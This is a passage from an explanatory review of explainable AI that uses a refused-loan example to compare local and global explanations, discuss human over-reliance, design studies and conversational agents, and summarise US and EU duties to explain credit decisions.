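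The local explanations highlighted the ten words that mattered most in a review, with red for words the model associated with fake reviews and green for genuine ones. "Chicago" was often red, apparently because people who imagine a stay name the city, while real guests mention particular places. A reader who doesn't know this can't tell what the red highlighting means.

Before starting, some participants read general guidelines, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones give more detail about where things are. Others worked through ten examples, guessing first and then seeing the right answer, the model's answer and the highlights. These tutorials raised accuracy to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the improvement was significant for two of the tutorial types. General guidelines and worked examples did not differ significantly. The model was right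 86% of the time, so people had picked up only a small part of what it had learned.

When people also had live help, accuracy rose above 70%. After a tutorial, they did about as well with coloured highlights alone as with stronger forms of help. Lai and colleagues see this as a way to leave more of the decision to the person. But colours can reveal the model's answer. A reader who sees mostly red could call the review fake without thinking about the words.

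People also did better with explanations of a simple model than with explanations of BERT, a neural network for language, although BERT was more accurate (91%). The more accurate model therefore isn't necessarily the better choice when people make the final decision.

Even the best human results were well below those of the model alone. A global introduction made the local highlights more useful, but people still didn't judge hotel reviews well. Ten examples may be too few to learn from, and the loan officer would have months to learn.

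### When checking is worth the effort

Many experiments have found that people accept wrong advice from an AI just as often with explanations as without them. Researchers often respond by forcing people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that such measures can reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that these measures aren't always necessary, because people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort of checking against the benefits.

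In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI that suggested the exit of a maze. They could accept its answer, check its explanation or solve the maze themselves. In an easy maze, explanations did little to reduce over-reliance on the AI, since people could check the answer without them. In a hard maze, explanations that were easy to check reduced over-reliance, while those that were harder to check helped less. Larger payments for correct answers also made people more careful.

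A simplified version of the reasoning is that checking pays when

$$d\,(1-p)\,B > c$$

Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the advice is right, d is the chance that the reader would find and correct a mistake by checking, B is the benefit of a correct decision, and c is the effort of checking.

Participants in the loan experiment had little financial reason to check the model's predictions. They earned a bonus of 12 pence per correct decision and had read that the model was 83% accurate, so they could expect even a check that caught every mistake to gain them only 0.17 × 12, or about 2 pence, per application. At the study's average pay of £9 an hour, that is worth eight seconds of work. At the true error rate of three in eight, it would have been worth 18 seconds. Nobody does this calculation while deciding, and people also like to get things right, but eight seconds isn't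 long to read an application with 11 features and a bar chart.

A real loan officer might have even less incentive. If the officer wrongly refuses Ana, she doesn't get her loan and the bank loses a customer, but the officer may never hear about the mistake.

In this account, the effort that matters is checking an explanation, which can differ a lot from the effort of reading it. In a maze, people can follow the highlighted path and see whether it runs into a wall. A Shapley value may be just as quick to read, but the officer has nothing to check it against. If the chart shows that Ana's debt contributed ½ to her refusal, the officer can't tell whether that is too much. The rule "missed payment and debt above 40% of income" is much easier to check, because Ana's file shows whether both conditions hold and the officer may have an opinion on whether they are good grounds for refusal.

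A global explanation takes more effort at the start but can make later checks easier. An officer who knows all three rules would notice if the screen showed a reason for a refusal that isn't in them. A summary such as six equal bars is easy to read but gives the officer no way to question a particular decision. An explanation of either scope seems dangerous when it appears to support the advice but contains nothing a reader could use to reject it.

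Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 personnel managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds: the important features for each applicant, counterfactuals, or the general ranking criteria. All three raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5, but none improved overall scores on a test that asked managers to judge five statements about what the dashboard showed. Only managers who rated their own knowledge of AI highly improved, and only with important features, from 2.0 correct answers to 3.4. Their starting score was unusually low, so some of that gain may be a return to normal. The managers didn't choose candidates in this experiment, but explanations that make people like a dashboard more without helping them understand it seem unlikely to make them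 more critical.

People sometimes skip the explanation altogether. In the studies reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often didn't read the explanations in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would. The researchers ask whether people would read more closely when the advice contradicts their first instinct. They also note that this is hard to measure, because testing people on an explanation encourages them to read it.

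Skipping also distorts effort ratings, because a researcher could mistake an ignored page for a clear one.

Another option is to show people the explanation without the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with decisions about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices than people without help but learned nothing about nutrition. People who saw only the explanation had to work out which choice it supported, and they made better choices and also learned about nutrition. Those with high need for cognition learned more. The AI was simulated, and Gajos and Mamykina don't know how well the approach would work with one that makes mistakes.

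At the bank, the screen could show that Ana missed a payment and has debts equal to 45% of her income, and leave the decision to the officer. Deciding this way would take more effort than reading "refuse", and it would give the officer a reason to look at both facts.

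## What users ask for, and what deployed systems give them

In the experiments so far, researchers chose both the explanation and the task. Designers of real products have to find out what people want to know, and lenders also have legal duties to explain. Interviews, prototypes and laws show when people need a local explanation and when they need a global one, but they rarely include a measure of mental effort, so they don't show how hard an explanation is to use.

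### Nine kinds of question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users wanted to know. To guide the interviews, the researchers wrote a question bank, a list of questions that existing explanation methods can answer. It has nine categories, shown here with examples from the loan model.

| Category | Example | Usual scope of the answer |
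| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Which past loans did the bank use to build the model? | Global |
| Output | What does the model decide, and what happens next? | Global |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Global |
| How | What rules does the model follow? | Global |
| Why | Why did the model refuse Ana? | Local |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her? | Local |
| What if | What would it decide if her debt were 42% of her income? | Local |
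| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would get her the loan? | Local |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the refusal? | Local |

A global explanation can sometimes also answer local questions. With all three rules, Ana could work out that she would still be refused with debt at 42%. She would have to find and apply the right rule herself, which a local explanation would make unnecessary. Liao and colleagues point out that a global explanation may also fail in some cases if it is only an approximation. For example, the two-rule surrogate gives no reason to an applicant refused under rule 3.

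The designers often ranked "why" questions highest, and users of every product asked them, typically after a surprising result. The designers expected "how" questions mainly from people with a background in AI or data analysis. The answers were also useful to people who check a system's quality or can adjust it. One designer couldn't imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about the AI, but thought doctors would want some confirmation of how it makes decisions.

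Many of the "how" questions were also narrow, such as which features were most important or whether the model used a particular one. Answering a global question doesn't always require describing the whole model. If Ana asks whether the bank considers her postcode, "no" is a complete answer that applies to every applicant, and it takes almost no effort to read.

People tended to ask about input and output when they started using a system, and less often in daily work. This fits the advice from cognitive load theory to teach the loan officer the general rules before they review their first file.

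Counterfactual questions ranked low and made up only three of the 170 user questions the designers recalled. But few products offered such answers at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. One designer had tried LIME on a tool for predicting clothing sales. LIME could attribute poor sales to a boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

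About two thirds of the products described their data or algorithm in general terms, while only 37.5% explained individual decisions, the kind of explanation the designers ranked highest. The designers mentioned obstacles including trade secrets, legal worries, release schedules and doctors' dislike of interruptions to their work.

These figures come from one company and are more than six years old. The designers also spoke for their users, and may have misjudged what those users would ask. Later work has developed the question bank but has not settled whether they did. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) uses it to guide the choice, design and evaluation of explanations. Paterakis and colleagues have since compiled a bank of 112 questions that also covers the data and how the model was built.

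### When non-experts want the global view

The designers' answers suggest that non-experts mostly want local explanations. But experts in other fields favoured global surrogates in a 2023 study by Zöller and colleagues, which Paterakis and colleagues cite. The 36 participants used software that builds many models automatically and lets people compare them. Those without training in machine learning mainly looked at performance figures and a small decision tree that imitated the model, and consulted local explanations less often. Those with training were more interested in how the software had built the models.

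The two findings are compatible because the users were making different decisions. Zöller's participants had to judge whether a model was fit to use, and the tree let them check whether the model behaved sensibly. A bank manager choosing between two loan models would be in the same position. Ana isn't choosing a model, so she has little reason to start with the tree.

Participants' knowledge of the subject may also have affected the results. Those with expertise in a field such as healthcare worked with data from that field, while others got a data set at random. Someone who knows little about strokes can't easily tell whether a decision tree for predicting them makes sense, even if they know a lot about machine learning.

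The experts in other fields rated their own understanding of the model at 3.05 out of 5 with the software's ordinary output, which everyone saw first, and 4.32 after using the explanations. The study did not measure mental effort, but many participants said the amount of information overwhelmed them, a feeling that usually passed after about 40 minutes. That may be acceptable for somebody choosing a model that will be used to judge thousands of people, but Ana is unlikely to spend 40 minutes on a letter.

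### Full and selective accounts of one decision

Even when people want a local explanation, they may disagree about how much it should contain. In a 2022 survey reported in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, 698 people each imagined one AI decision and ranked six written explanations of it. The decisions were a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, two medical results and two film recommendations. For Ana, the six explanations would be roughly:

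- Complete: every factor behind the refusal.
- Counterfactual: what would have got her the loan.
- Contrast with another person: how she differs from somebody who was approved.
- Contrast with the past: what has changed since the bank last approved her.
- Brief similar case: one or two things she shares with another refused applicant.
- Full similar case: everything relevant that she shares with that applicant.

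Across all the decisions, people ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, usefulness, trust and improving their understanding of the decision. But they ranked it among the worst for helping them tell important information from unimportant, the survey's measure of extraneous load.

The refused loan was an exception, where the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant were the most popular and the complete explanation did less well than elsewhere. One likely reason is that a refused applicant wants to know what to do next. For the late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. These results don't support a general rule that people prefer explanations with only one or two causes, even though people often explain things to each other that way.

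People also differed over being compared with others. Of those who commented, 14 didn't want it, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people. Participants in the heart disease experiment were similarly divided over local and global explanations. A bank that uses one format for everyone will probably annoy some customers.

The survey gives little evidence of how much effort the explanations took. Participants ranked the six explanations against each other, so one had to come last even if all were easy. They found the difficulty of the information manageable in every scenario, with averages above 3.5 out of 5. However, the decisions were imaginary, and the survey did not test whether participants understood the explanations.

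### Local and global views on one screen

A designer who doesn't know which question a reader will ask can offer both kinds of explanation. *Making SHAP Rap* (Chromik) describes SHAPRap, a 2021 prototype that does this for loan requests. Its local view is a table of applicants, with each value shaded red if it raised the predicted risk of default and green if it lowered that risk. Its global view uses a box plot, a chart of how widely numbers are spread, to show how much each value contributed across all past cases.

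Applicants with the same debt can have different Shapley values for it, a weakness that the box plots address. A wide box would show Ana that the effect of debt depends on something else. SHAPRap also marks very unusual contributions with an orange circle and describes in a sentence the part of the screen the user points at.

Sixteen people with graduate degrees explored the prototype for 10 to 15 minutes, then used the global view to predict the model's output for six applicants. On average, they rated their understanding at about 4 out of 7, a rating that meant they knew which features mattered more than others. Eleven people rated their understanding 4 or more, but only six of them predicted better than random guessing. Some participants found the screen overwhelming at first, and several said the sentences helped them make sense of the charts. One suggested a summary for each loan and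 another for the whole model.

Chromik measured understanding and satisfaction, but not mental effort. No group saw only one of the two views, so we can't tell whether the combination helped or merely gave people more to study.

Radensky and colleagues tested a paper recommender with some people who had only local explanations and others who also had a global one. In the first study, people with only local explanations opened an individual one 9.3 times on average, compared with 2.7 times for people who had both kinds. This suggests that a global explanation can change how people use local ones, but the difference may partly reflect the design, since only people without the global explanation could keep several local ones open. Nine of the study's 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this about the global explanation.

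People who had both kinds of explanation also wanted the local ones to vary less. The recommender was designed to add some randomness to its local terms so that users would have more to adjust. Once people could adjust the global list instead, they seemed to want the local terms to match it.

The researchers recorded how long participants took but didn't ask them about effort. In the second study, when the topic was misinformation on social media, people with only the global list were faster than those with both explanations. The list showed at once that the recommender gave too much weight to "covid", whereas people relying on local explanations had to compare several to notice this.

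This evidence is weak. Each group had only seven or eight people, times were rounded to half a minute, and the difference did not appear for the other topic. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they thought they could explain what should change. A follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for any version. The participants may have been able to judge many papers from the title alone.

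### Choosing a second explanation

Both designs leave users to work out how the two explanations fit together. In 2025, Xuan and colleagues proposed a framework to help designers choose pairs that are easier to combine. In one example, the global explanation shows that location matters most for house prices, while the local one shows that size matters more for a particular home. Seeing both could keep a buyer from applying the general ranking to every house.

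The framework also assumes that each addition to an explanation helps the reader less than the one before, because people find further information harder to process. It therefore advises against pairing types of explanation that overlap heavily, such as decision rules and counterfactuals.

For Ana, that advice could be wrong. The three rules contain everything she needs to work out her counterfactual, so stating it as well is redundant. But working it out takes effort, and people given rule lists about aliens took much longer to answer counterfactual questions than to make predictions. A sentence telling her to pay off 1,500 would save her that work. Redundant text adds effort when readers have to check that it agrees with the first text, but it saves effort when it does a calculation for them.

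Xuan and colleagues have not tested the 2025 framework on users. They warn that overly complex pairs could increase cognitive load, and leave that question for future studies. The incremental explanations of house prices have been tested. They connect a general account to narrower ones by starting with the majority of houses and adding only what differs for the rest.

### Explanations in conversation

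A conversation could spare people from choosing between charts. Paterakis and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and preferred to ask their own questions in ordinary language. They also wanted to know whether an explanation was correct and to get explanations for particular groups of cases. Some of the designers in Liao and colleagues' study had similarly noticed users moving from broad questions to very specific ones as they came to trust a system.

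Paterakis and colleagues propose a language-model agent that would run suitable explanation methods and describe the results in terms the user understands. A domain expert who asks whether a model is any good might get a simple answer about its accuracy, while a data scientist asking about the same model could get detailed diagnostics. The paper describes a design, so it doesn't show how much effort such an agent would save.

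Each answer in a conversation can be short, so the reader has less to hold in mind at once, but they have to think of the questions and remember the earlier answers. Ana might ask why she was refused, read that her debt was too high, and leave without learning that her missed payment counted too. The credit card chatbot tested in 2026 reduced this kind of misreading by correcting the user before answering, but that result is about unsupported conclusions, not mental effort.

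More information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. In a 2023 study with 70 participants that Paterakis and colleagues describe, people who received more relevant information spent longer on the task without doing significantly better. The information became useful only after they had used the system several times, so it would suit the loan officer better than Ana.

Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on a model. Paterakis and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations of individual recommendations made people more likely to accept them, including the wrong ones. Those explanations were not conversational. A chatbot could increase over-reliance if its fluent answers sound convincing, or reduce it if people use the chatbot to question the advice. A test would therefore have to include cases where the model is wrong.

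### US credit refusals

Most people in Ana's position will get a letter instead of a chatbot, and US law governs what the letter must contain. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually considered. The lender must therefore give a local explanation, but it doesn't have to describe how its model works in general.

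The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB advises in its guidance that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Four is also Cowan's estimate of how many items working memory can hold, but the CFPB cites no experiment for its figure, and an applicant can read the reasons one at a time without remembering them all.

Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Ana's bank could write just "payment history" and "debt in relation to income". That would be even shorter than the rule that refused her, but she wouldn't know about the 40% limit or that fixing either problem would be enough. She would have to guess or call the bank.

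The reasons can also depend on the comparison the lender makes. For lenders that use a points system, the guidance accepts two methods, among others. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose Ana's bank used points:

| Factor | Ana's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
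| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Ana's biggest shortfall is 15 points for payment history when she is compared with all applicants, but 12 points for debt when she is compared with those who just passed. This is the same problem as choosing a reference applicant for Shapley values, and Ana may never find out which comparison the bank used.

Ana may also receive a second list. If the bank used a credit score from a credit reporting company, a separate law requires the bank to disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five in some cases. Under the CFPB's guidance, this list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal. The two lists could overlap without matching, and she would have to work out which one explains the decision.

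The CFPB has archived its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which dealt with the sample forms for these notices. Changes to the credit rule also took effect on 21 July 2026. The three listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) deal with discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

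### European duties to explain

European law requires more than a list of factors. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on a customer in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard.

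The required explanation is mainly local because it concerns how a company used one person's data, although the principles may apply to other people too. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. For Ana, that would be a counterfactual that includes the 40% limit, which is more useful than the two phrases a US notice could contain. But the Court was interpreting a legal right and did not test which explanations people can understand.

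Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess whether people are creditworthy. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This is again a duty to give a local explanation, but the explanation must also cover the people and procedures around the model. If a loan officer had reviewed Ana's refusal, the bank would have to explain how the model's output influenced the decision.

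Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, so a bank would need to check the current text for the date. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.
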